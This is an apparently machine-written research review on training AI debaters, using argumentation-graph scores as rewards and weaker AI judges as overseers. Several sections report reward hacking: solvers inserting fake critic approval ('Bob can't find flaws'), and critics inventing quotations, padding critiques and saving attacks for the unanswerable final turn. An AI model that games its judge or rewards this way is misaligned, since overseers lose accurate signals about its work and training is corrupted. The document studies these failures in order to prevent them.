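# Formal argumentation semantics as reward signals for training AI debaters

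## Debate training and the argument graph

Formal argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence research, represents a dispute as a graph. Each argument is a point, each objection is an arrow from one point to another, and a fixed rule determines from the arrows which arguments to accept. Researchers built these rules so that computers could reason from conflicting information. A few have since proposed using them to score the arguments of language models that learn by debating each other, and training the models on the scores. This would combine formal argumentation with debate training, two fields that developed separately.

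### Debate as a way of training

People train AI systems partly by judging their outputs, which works as long as the judge can tell good answers from bad ones. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a method for answers that are too hard to check this way. A second AI points out flaws in the first AI's answer. Because these criticisms may themselves be spurious or hard to assess, the first AI can reply, and the second can then point out flaws in the reply. At the end of the exchange, a judge decides which AI won the debate.

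Two debaters, which today would be language models, see the same question, and each states an answer. Nobody assigns sides, so both may defend the same answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning. Irving and colleagues had in mind a human judge, or a model that predicts the human's verdict, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

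The hope for debate training rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater does best by telling the truth, even when the judge could never have found the truth alone. "AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

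With best play, the debaters follow a single line of argument rather than listing everything relevant to Alaska and Bali, and a debater who drops the line to start another has in effect conceded. The judge therefore sees one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. The path is informative because a strong opponent chose the most damaging reply at every fork. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about which opening was better from one game of Go between strong players.

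Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, gives a clearer picture of what debate could achieve. Suppose the judge can only run quick checks, and the question is how many prime numbers lie below some very large bound. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After a hundred splits, a range of 2^100 numbers shrinks to a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. A quick judge who inspects one AI's answer and evidence can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. The same judge watching a perfectly played debate can settle problems in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is a far larger class and which includes perfect play in any game of limited length.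 Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy. Real debaters don't play perfectly, and real judges are not algorithms with known error rates.

In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two players, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time; when the players chose the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. These results give some support to the central claim, but the setting favored that claim because players could choose misleading pixels but not invent them. A language model can invent evidence, such as an inspection report.

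They also discussed at length how the idea might fail. People may believe whatever they want to hear. A judge may be unable to follow a long exchange even if each step can be checked. And training a very capable system to be as convincing as possible "sounds dangerous", as they put it. They rejected the obvious fix of rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, because nobody has a prior definition of honesty to compute such a reward from, and two debaters with a shared interest could agree on a consistent set of lies. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the plain-language announcement of the proposal, concedes that humans "might simply be poor judges". In the original design, the debaters learn only from the judge's verdict, so the judge's weaknesses affect what they learn.

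### One reward for a whole debate

The debaters learn by reinforcement learning. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard account, in which an agent has a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of those numbers. For a debater, the situation is the question plus the transcript so far, the action is the next utterance, and the policy is the language model.

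Debate as first proposed supplies an outcome reward, a single number given at the end for winning or losing. Every utterance on the winning side receives this reward, including the bad ones. Recent practice is similar. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) set the debater Alice's reward to her share of a weaker model's votes, and gave the rebuttal the same reward as the opening solution.

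The credit assignment problem is working out how much credit each action deserves for a final result, and it gets harder as the number of actions grows. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem in language models, describes agents that take a hundred or more turns, where one wrong step at turn three draws the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it. *EIBench* (2026), which trains models for emotionally difficult conversations, faces the same problem in dialogue, where it is unclear from the final score which turns helped and which hurt. An outcome reward can still help, because good utterances turn up more often on the winning side over enough debates, and training can pick up the difference. But learning this way is slow and noisy, and in a debate the opponent adds more noise, since a sound point may lose only because the reply to it was brilliant.

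The reward for an utterance could be its credit. Zhang defines the credit of a step as the difference in expected final reward between that step and some alternative, with everything before the step held fixed and the episode continuing under the same conditions. Measuring this in a debate means restarting from every utterance, probably many times, which takes a lot of compute. Any estimate that takes less, such as another model's opinion of the step or a score from an argument graph, is a proxy until someone checks it against such restarts. Even perfect credit would be credit for the judge's verdict, including any errors the judge makes.

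Irving and colleagues had already considered judging debates step by step. In one variant, a fresh pair of debaters makes each pair of statements and the judge decides every pair separately, so a debater at step seven has no reason to defend a lie from step two. But the judge must then rate statements in the middle of a debate, which can be harder than picking the winner at the end. An amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes. They also noted that a win-or-lose verdict gives a debater who is behind every reason to gamble on something misleading. They suggested that a graded score would discourage gambles that lower the average result, but it would be harder for the judge to give. Both ideas require finer judgments than people can comfortably make, which is why an automatic scoring rule looks attractive here.

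### Arguments as a graph

The usual starting point for such rules is Dung's (1995) *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung wanted a precise account of an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and began with an argument between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war. I says that negotiation is impossible because A's government does not recognise I's. A answers that I's government doesn't recognise A's either. So far, neither can claim victory. Then I adds that A's government is a terrorist government, which would justify withholding recognition. Dung represents this exchange as three arguments and three attacks. The first two arguments attack each other, and the third attacks A's.

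An argumentation framework, in Dung's sense, consists of a set of arguments and a relation that specifies which arguments attack which. Dung treats each argument as a node in a graph, and its role depends only on its links to other arguments. The framework does not represent an argument's wording, its evidence or the speaker's reputation.

Later work added a second kind of arrow, for support. *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) writes such a graph as (A, R⁻, R⁺), where A is a finite set of arguments, a pair (b, a) in R⁻ means that b attacks a, and a pair (c, a) in R⁺ means that c supports a. Some versions also give every argument a base score, a number for its strength before any attacks or support. Below, "argument graph" covers all of these, and the root claim is the argument that states the disputed position.

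A semantics is a rule for evaluating the arguments in an argument graph. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin define it in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics* as a formal method for identifying the outcome of the conflict in any framework, and they stress that the method selects arguments purely by the shape of the graph. The word "semantics" is therefore a little misleading, since the rule doesn't need to know what the arguments mean. Dung's rules separate the arguments one can accept together from the rest. Gradual semantics give each argument a number. A third family uses centrality measures from the study of networks, such as PageRank, which Google first used to rank web pages by the links between them.

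We can compare these rules using an invented debate between Alice and Bob about whether a closed bridge can reopen. Each utterance counts as one argument.

| Utterance | Debater | Content | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Alice | The bridge is safe to reopen. | none (root claim) |
| b1 | Bob | Inspectors found a crack in a main girder. | attacks a1 |
| a2 | Alice | That report concerned another bridge. | attacks b1 |
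| b2 | Bob | The serial number in the report matches this bridge. | attacks a2 |
| a3 | Alice | The bridge passed a load test last week. | supports a1 |

We assume that the crack is real and the bridge is unsafe, so Bob is right. In the argument graph, b2 attacks a2, a2 attacks b1, and b1 attacks the root claim a1, while a3 supports a1. The graph has no loops, and nothing attacks b2 or a3.

In the final turn, Alice uses a3 to open a new line of argument instead of answering b2. Under the original debate rules, this looks like a concession, and a judge who knew the instructions might treat it as one. In the graph, a3 is another reason for a1, and how much it helps a1 depends entirely on the semantics.

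### The proposal, and what it would have to deliver

The proposal under study is to turn a debate transcript into an argument graph, score the utterances with a semantics, and reward each debater according to its utterances' scores. Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues tried a version of this with PageRank in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*. The closest work to the proposal is a more recent paper without opposing debaters, *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to write arguments for and against a claim. A gradual semantics combined those arguments into a strength for the claim, and the reward, from −100 to 100, depended on how well that strength matched the claim's known label of true, false or uncertain. This shows that a semantics can be used to compute a training reward. But the reward covers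 the whole set of arguments rather than each utterance, and computing it requires knowing the right answer in advance, whereas debate is supposed to work without it.

A usable reward would have to meet four requirements, the first of which is that it be computable. Applying the rule to a finished graph is the easy part, although a training run needs one number and some rules don't give one. When two arguments attack each other, Baroni and colleagues note, a semantics may abstain or offer two opposite outcomes. Getting the graph is harder, because a real transcript is only text, without the arrows already drawn in the bridge debate. The arguments also need base scores, and *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) observes that earlier work mostly avoided the problem by using hand-curated synthetic graphs.

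Training also needs a reward for each utterance, preferably a graded one. If Bob wins the bridge debate, an outcome reward penalises a2 and a3 equally, though a2 is a false statement about a report and a3 may be a true statement that misses the point. Bricman and colleagues turned away from Dung's rules because they place an argument either in an accepted set or out of it. A debater that improves slightly may therefore get the same reward as before, and learning depends on small improvements changing the reward.

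The reward must also be hard to game. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the task it was meant to measure, and debaters are in a good position to do this because they write the arguments that become the graph. Fluent prose and fatigue don't affect a fixed rule, but it also scores a graph the same way when a debater is exploiting it. If extra supporters raise the score of a1, training will push Alice to produce them, whether or not they add anything. And if a language model draws the arrows, that model is effectively a judge, and debaters can learn to fool it.

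The last and hardest of the four requirements is that the reward be higher for true positions. In the bridge debate, this means that a1 should come out weak and Bob's utterances should earn more than Alice's. Misra and colleagues say that their graph score measures only how well an argument withstands the attacks present, not truth or persuasion. The same limitation applies to any rule that uses only the graph's arrows. If a second bridge were sound, the crack report really did concern another structure, and Bob had fabricated the serial number, the debaters could still produce the same five utterances. The graph would then be the same, and so would the scores. Base scores could distinguish the two cases, but only if whoever sets them already knows something about the bridge.

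Truth can still affect the outcome through the debaters' arguments. An honest Alice at the second bridge would probably have answered b2 with the right serial number, adding another arrow to the graph. A rule based only on arrows can favour true positions to the extent that false ones attract attacks their defenders cannot answer. This is very nearly the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, with the added condition that the refutation must appear in the graph as an arrow.

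## Rewards from a judge: what trained debaters learn

A graph score would replace the judge's verdict as the reward in debate training, so it has to work better than the verdict. The best evidence on how well the verdict works comes from Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained a language model on mathematics problems with and without an opponent and tracked both the model's answers and the judge's reliability.

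### Training against a weaker judge

The model in training was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model judged a stronger one, which is the situation debate is meant for. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Each had a known answer, but in the debate runs the team used these answers only to measure progress.

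One model plays both debaters, under different prompts. Kenton and colleagues call them Alice and Bob, but this report calls them the solver and the critic to avoid confusion with the pair in the bridge debate. The solver writes out a solution with a final answer, and the critic replies with one critique. Each reasons in private first, and the judge sees only what they write afterwards. The judge then decides eight times, independently, whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is r, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favor the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

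For comparison, the team also trained two solvers without a critic. One learned from the judge's votes alone. The other had no judge and earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its performance gives a rough ceiling for what a judge's reward could achieve.

Measuring the judge takes some care. If three quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything agrees with the answer key 75% of the time without distinguishing right from wrong at all. The team therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

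MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP counts correct answers that the judge accepted, TN wrong answers it rejected, FP wrong answers it accepted and FN correct answers it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose votes have nothing to do with correctness scores about 0. Kenton and colleagues treat a fall in this number during training as the sign of reward hacking.

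At its peak, the solver with a critic answered 74.7% of held-out problems correctly, against 72.6% for the solver without one and 77.3% for the solver trained on known answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on known answers. The gain of about two percentage points is modest and rests on four debate runs, three runs without a critic and one run with known answers. The team estimated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the peak without a critic, but acknowledged that this figure is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

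The results after the peak matter more, because on a task without an answer key, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge became less reliable. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its best. The solver took longer to reach its peak with debate, because the team cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep two-player training stable and used half of each batch to train the critic.

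### What the reward taught

Solvers without a critic learned to add comments to their solutions in the voice of the judge or an absent critic. About 90% of solutions had such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. One problem was to count the possible after-lunch typing orders for a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The solver answered 2^7 = 128 and added a review in the absent critic's voice: "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." The judge accepted the answer, but the correct count is 704, because the ninth letter might arrive at any point in the afternoon, or the secretary might have typed it before lunch. Over the same training run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

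Debate got rid of most of this in solvers, although they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Some critiques identified real errors. In one transcript, a solver gave the minimum of an expression as a value that no permitted numbers could produce, and the critic explained the mistake in fewer than a hundred words. But critics also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes, but they sometimes won one or two, which was enough to increase the critic's reward of 1 − r.

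Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was correct. Later they hardly ever did, even though their prompt told them to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Critics received almost no reward for confirming a correct solution. Critics given a different prompt, which simply asked for the strongest case against the solution, ended up behaving the same way. The reward similarly led solvers told to give wrong answers to abandon that instruction and reach nearly the usual peak accuracy.

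Critics also learned to win by writing longer critiques. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew until the critic won on almost every problem, and Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. They then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the number of words over the limit. Training was stable under all three limits, though at 150 words critics became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. Even in the successful runs, critics used bold type and capitals, and demanded that the judge rule against a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

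In other runs, the team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to under fifty words. Critics then bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver rebut the critic made this judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level of debate under the normal judge. The rebuttals used capitals and made accusations of their own. Rebuttals gave no advantage under the normal judge.

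Kenton and colleagues are not very worried about a critic that lies. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer from the debate, so the critic's job is to put pressure on that answer, much as a defence attorney argues a case regardless of guilt. They worry more that a limit strict enough to stop the hacking may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

### Fixes that failed

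Some simpler remedies did worse than training the solver with only the judge. One was to show the judge two solutions and reward the better one, in the hope that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. Solvers learned to game this judge faster because it preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Another was to make the solver write short numbered steps that the judge could check one by one. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell more steeply, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics. Breaking a text into small arguments may therefore not be enough to make it easier to judge.

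The team also tried training only the critic, with the answer key available. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. So it could recognise errors that it struggled to convey to the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change for the critic to learn how to do this from them.

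### Results from other experiments

Before 2026, the main evidence on training debaters came from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). Two copies of a small model argued for opposite answers to a question about a short story, and the judge could see only the passages they quoted. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a lone "consultant", who argues for an assigned answer without an opponent, brought no such gain. The consultant also grew repetitive, and by the end of training 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. However, the judge was just as accurate when the debaters had no chance to reply to each other, so refutation seems to have contributed little, although debate is supposed to depend on it.

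Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much closer to the DeepMind one, with mathematics problems and a weaker judge. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, solvers became more accurate, but reward hacking got worse. Critics attacked solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they contained an error, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. When the critic had the last word, it learned to agree with the solution at first and denounce it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

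Solvers still improved under such a judge because training compares several solutions to the same problem, which pushes in the right direction as long as correct ones do slightly better on average. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues used an easier set of problems, which the starting model had nearly mastered, and they think this is why that team handicapped the model by cutting its reasoning short. It is unclear whether the easier problems also explain the worse hacking, because the experiments used different models and rules too. Separating the possible causes would take further runs.

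Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, examined how much of the benefit comes from training the critic rather than just having one. They used best-of-N selection instead of training. For each question they sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a judge gave every pair a score J(a, c), its probability that solution a was correct after reading critique c. Picking the highest-scoring of n solutions imitates training pressure on the solver, and picking the lowest-scoring of m critiques imitates it on the critic. In the limit of large n and m, the process selects the solution a that maximises min_c J(a, c), which is the solution with the highest score after its most damaging critique.

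On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the win rate but lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding a critic reversed this. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of using ordinary ones made almost no difference. A follow-up analysis suggests that much of the gain came from averaging the judge's score over many critiques, which reduces noise.

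This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiment, where preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs without one, and the team concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver. Both findings could be right. Best-of-N treats each of its 28 main questions separately, so it cannot find a trick that works on all of them. Reinforcement learning can, and Kenton and colleagues found signs that fooling the judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. A solver trained long enough against a fixed critic can find that critic's blind spots too. Training against any fixed graph score will involve the same kind of search for weaknesses.

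A critic also needs a judge that can use what it says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic, again without training. In three pairings, a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, mostly because the judge stopped endorsing wrong ones. In the other two, it had no effect. The critic helped when it was better at spotting errors than the judge was alone, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In one of the pairings where the critic had no effect, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

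Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A June update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which added mathematics, describes the condition more simply as a minimum level of ability in the judge. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states a related contrast. For a graph score, the more useful finding from Elasky and colleagues may be that extra argument added little. A single critique helped as much as a full debate with rebuttals, and on the programming problems a second independent advocate could not make up for the lack of a critic. They measured only verdicts, though, and later turns might still help in training.

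### What a graph score would have to fix

Replacing the judge's votes with a graph score might not fix even the problem of emphasis, which looks like the easiest. Bold type and capitals disappear once an utterance becomes a point with arrows, but emphasis can still sway the model that draws the arrows. The judge in the DeepMind experiment had explicit instructions to ignore persuasive language.

The effect of length is harder to remove. A graph doesn't record word count, but a long critique may break up into several arguments with an arrow each, and under many scoring rules more arrows mean more weight. A critic that used to win by writing more words could then win by padding its critique with more points. A cap on the number of arguments would help as the word limit did, with the same risk of excluding a good one.

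Penalties can also backfire. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained models to answer questions from supplied documents, with rewards based on easily computed measures of word overlap. The models learned to copy the documents, and a common penalty for bad formatting, meant to discourage gaming, pushed the copying rate to 0.99, compared with 0.27 with text cleaning alone. Accuracy on a set of medical questions fell from 51% before training to 21% after. The models gamed the reward even though it was a fixed formula, as a graph score would be, with no judge involved in the training.

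Bluffing could be rewarded more than it is now. In the bridge debate, a rule that considers only arrows would reward Bob as much for an invented serial number as for a real one, whereas a judge might at least check. Under that rule, only a reply from Alice could counter the invention. The rebuttals that steadied DeepMind's weakened judge are somewhat encouraging here, but nobody can reply to the last argument in a debate, so it enters the graph unattacked. The critics who saved their denunciation for the final turn would therefore do well under such a rule.

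The remaining problem is assigning credit. When a solution and its rebuttal share one reward, as they do in the DeepMind experiment, a bad rebuttal lowers the reward for a good solution. To reduce this effect, the training procedure picks one turn at random for each problem, keeps the earlier turns fixed, samples several versions of the chosen turn and plays each one out to a verdict. The model learns only from the chosen turn, and differences in reward between its versions reflect that turn plus random variation in the turns that follow. Arnesen and colleagues had used a similar method, sampling two speeches at each of a debater's two turns, which gives four possible endings. They rewarded each opening speech with the judge's average confidence over the two endings that followed from it.

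A graph score therefore has to improve on more than a bare win-or-loss reward. These methods already estimate what a turn contributed, although each comparison requires more debate and another round of judging. But they give each utterance a single number, even if it is a solution with nine sound steps and one bluff. A graph could score all ten steps separately from one transcript, which would help if its scores can distinguish the bluff from the sound steps.

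## Turning a transcript into an argument graph

The scoring rules of formal argumentation take a graph as input, but a debate produces only text. A person or a model first has to identify the arguments in the text and decide which ones attack or support which others. Researchers call this task argument mining and now mostly use language models for it. In debate training, such a model would help determine the reward, so its mistakes would introduce errors into the reward.

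### The steps from text to graph

In the bridge debate, each utterance is a single sentence and a single argument. Real utterances can run to several paragraphs and include sentences that aren't part of any argument, so the first step is to mark the passages, or spans, that state a claim or a reason. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) prompts a language model to do this. An optional follow-up prompt merges spans that paraphrase each other, so that five versions of one point don't become five arguments. Another rewrites each span so that it makes sense alone. In a2, "that report" would become something like "the inspection report about the cracked girder".

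The next step is to draw the arrows between arguments. Usually, a model looks at two arguments at a time and chooses between "attack", "support" and "no relation". Pirozelli and colleagues need fewer questions because they start from the main conclusion, ask which arguments bear on it directly, and repeat the question for each argument they find.

Some objections fit this scheme badly. Suppose someone argues that it rained because the lawn is wet, and an opponent replies that the sprinkler ran overnight. The opponent accepts that the lawn is wet and disputes only the step from there to rain. If the graph has nodes only for claims, the objection's arrow has to point at one of the two claims, and neither is quite right. Pirozelli and colleagues add a node for the step itself, so that the objection can attack it. The same problem would arise if Bob answered a3 by saying that the load test used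 only light vehicles.

Choices made at this stage limit what any semantics can do later. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, let an argument attack or support only earlier arguments. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, apply the same rule to speeches in the European Parliament. The rule is natural for a conversation and prevents loops, but it also excludes the mutual attack in Dung's example of the two governments. A's reply would attack I's claim, but I's claim could not attack A's reply, so A would gain an advantage merely by speaking second.

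### One wrong arrow

In the bridge debate, the attack from b2 on a2 is probably the hardest arrow to detect. "The serial number in the report matches this bridge" contains no word of disagreement, so a model has to infer from the matching number that the report is not about another bridge. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) lists implicit criticism among the things that all the tested models tend to miss.

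Suppose the model labels b2 as irrelevant to a2. Then b2 has no arrows, and nothing attacks a2, Alice's false statement about the report. Bob now seems never to have answered the attack on b1, his only objection to the root claim, and a3 still supports that claim. A rule that discounts b1 because of this attack will shift its result towards Alice, even though the transcript is the same.

Other readings are less clearly mistakes. Since b2 is also a reason to believe b1, a careful reader might draw a support arrow from b2 to b1 and leave a2 unattacked. The same reader might take a3 as an attack on b1, because a bridge that has just passed a load test seems less likely to have a dangerous crack. Nobody answers a3, so this arrow would also leave b1 under an unanswered attack. The semantics scores whichever graph it is given and provides no way to choose between them.

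### How accurate the arrows are

Most studies report accuracy as an F1 score. For the label "attack", precision P is the share of the model's attack labels that are correct, and recall R is the share of real attacks that the model finds. The F1 score combines them as 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 scores only 0.45. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

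The most impressive figures come from *The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2025), which reports a macro F1 of 94.4 out of 100 on student essays and 0.81 out of 1 on short argumentative texts. The first figure measures how well a model marks, word by word, where arguments begin and end, and it drops to 87 if the whole span has to match exactly. Only the second measures how well a model identifies the arrows between arguments. In that test, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 labelled pairs of arguments as support, attack or neither, but people had already marked the arguments, and Cakar and Kristensson sampled the unrelated pairs so that they made up half of the test.

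Unrelated pairs are far more common in a whole transcript. A debate with n arguments has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of a later and an earlier argument, so 25 arguments make 300 pairs. If every argument after the first responds to exactly one earlier argument, 24 of these pairs should have an arrow and 276 shouldn't. Cakar and Kristensson's model correctly left 82.5% of unrelated pairs without an arrow. At that rate it would draw about 48 wrong arrows and find 19 or 20 of the real ones, so about seven in ten arrows in the graph would be wrong. The bridge debate has only ten possible arrows, four of them real, but the model would still get all ten right only about 15% of the time if its errors were independent.

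Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, came closer to these conditions by testing every pair of arguments that shared a paragraph in 80 essays. Of the 2,407 pairs, two thirds were unrelated and only 42 were attacks. Their best method reached a macro F1 of 0.585, with an F1 of 0.427 for attacks. With so few attacks, changing a few labels would noticeably change the attack score, and essays may be an unfair test because their writers rarely attack their own claims. Cakar and Kristensson's system drew about one attack for every four supports in the first Obama-McCain debate in 2008, and one for every twelve in a risk assessment.

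Both tests started from spans that people had marked. Pirozelli and colleagues also ran their system on raw essays, where its F1 score for finding links was 0.41 out of 100. Much of this is due to strict scoring, which counts a span as wrong if it is off by one word, along with every link attached to it. With the correct spans supplied, the score rose to 22.9 on essays and 51.5 on medical abstracts. On short arguments from a textbook, where a human annotator ignored small differences in wording, 81% of the links between matching spans were right. Pirozelli and colleagues also noticed that the graphs varied considerably from run to run. In training, identical transcripts could therefore earn different rewards, and averaging over several graphs would multiply the compute required.

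The test by Cunningham and colleagues is the most relevant here because it used real debates from the European Parliament. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 74% of the 481 pairs correctly, and the human coders agreed on only 76.6%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 between coders. A third coder settled each disagreement, so the label counted as correct was often one that another expert had rejected. A better model may not raise accuracy much if people cannot agree on the right graph.

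Models do better at the easier task of telling whether an argument is for or against a given thesis. Pietroń and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 did this correctly in 91.9% of cases on a collection from debate websites, and in 78.0% on another collection that also included sentences that were not arguments. This is of limited use for debate training, because a debater's side is usually obvious, and applying the semantics requires knowing which of the opponent's arguments an utterance answers.

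GPT-5.2 is the newest model in any of these tests and is no longer among the best, so current models probably make fewer errors. But they may be too expensive for a training run, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of arguments. Cakar and Kristensson fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for the task, then kept costs down by using a much smaller model with about 500 million parameters and a score of 0.79. For the same reason, Cunningham and colleagues built their graphs with Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right on 68% of the pairs. A training run would need graphs for many thousands of debates, so the incentive to use a cheap model would be even stronger.

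### Weights and base scores

Some gradual semantics also need a weight for each arrow, and most need a base score for each argument. Alfano and colleagues derive the weights from the probabilities that a language model assigns to "attack", "support" and "unrelated". In their experiments, they draw an arrow if its label is more probable than the other two combined, and use the difference as its weight. An attack with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and one with 0.55 gets only 0.1. This limits the effect of arrows the model is unsure about. But the attack from b2 on a2 would disappear if the model gave it a probability of 0.45, and a mistake the model is confident about would still count almost in full.

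The simplest base score is a constant. Cunningham and colleagues give each proposal before the parliament 0.5, the midpoint, so that the arguments for and against it determine its strength. Each argument from a speech gets 0.2, a value that gave reasonable results in early trials. Their overall conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with 0.15 and 0.25 for the speech arguments, but some individual results changed considerably. In one summary of a debate, 37% of proposals had a strength within 0.1 of their value in the full debate when the base score was 0.15, compared with 59% when it was 0.25. A reward depends on individual strengths, so this sensitivity matters more for training than it did for their study. They also mention that the base score could depend on how often speakers make an argument, but in debate training that would reward debaters for repeating themselves.

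Another option is to ask a language model how strong each argument is. Alfano and colleagues found that the answers bunch together. In a debate about a carbon tax, every argument got 0.8 or 0.9. They therefore adjust the model's answer τₚ according to how predictable the argument's wording is:

τ = τₚ × (1 + m − m̄)

Here m is the average log-probability of the argument's words given the text before them, rescaled so that the least predictable argument in the debate gets 0 and the most predictable gets 1, and m̄ is the average of m over all arguments. Results below 0 are set to 0, and results above 1 are set to 1. If m̄ is 0.5, an argument the model rated 0.6 can end up anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. In the carbon tax debate, an appeal to "the immediate economic reality" fell from 0.9 to 0.40, while the claim that the revenue could pay for renewable energy rose from 0.8 to 1.

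The adjusted scores are more spread out, but that doesn't make them more accurate. Alfano and colleagues tested the method on ten debates they created for the test, and did not compare the scores with human ratings of the arguments. Predictability may also be the wrong thing to reward, since the best evidence in a debate is often a surprising fact, such as an unexpected match between serial numbers. Language models also predict repeated text easily, so a debater could probably raise its base scores by repeating earlier parts of the transcript.

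### Plausible and valid inferences

Bricman and colleagues apply PageRank to arguments in a method called ArgRank. To measure how much one argument supports another, they use natural language inference models, which estimate whether one piece of text implies another. They tested whether these models can distinguish a valid inference from a fallacy that looks like it.

Bricman and colleagues used a language model to help write 100 examples each of a valid argument form and a fallacy, and checked them by hand. The inference models had to give the valid examples higher scores. The valid form was modus tollens (if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P), and the fallacy was denying the antecedent (if P then Q; not P; therefore not Q). One example started from the premise that if a dog detects an intruder, it barks. In the valid version, the dog is silent, so it has not detected an intruder. In the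 fallacious version, the dog has not detected an intruder, so it does not bark, but this does not follow because dogs also bark for other reasons. The valid version scored 0.82 and the fallacy 0.57.

They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen valid example scores higher than a randomly chosen fallacy. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. They found that larger models did worse, the opposite of what they expected. The smallest model, with 22 million parameters, reached about 0.7, while the largest, with 304 million, reached about 0.48, no better than guessing.

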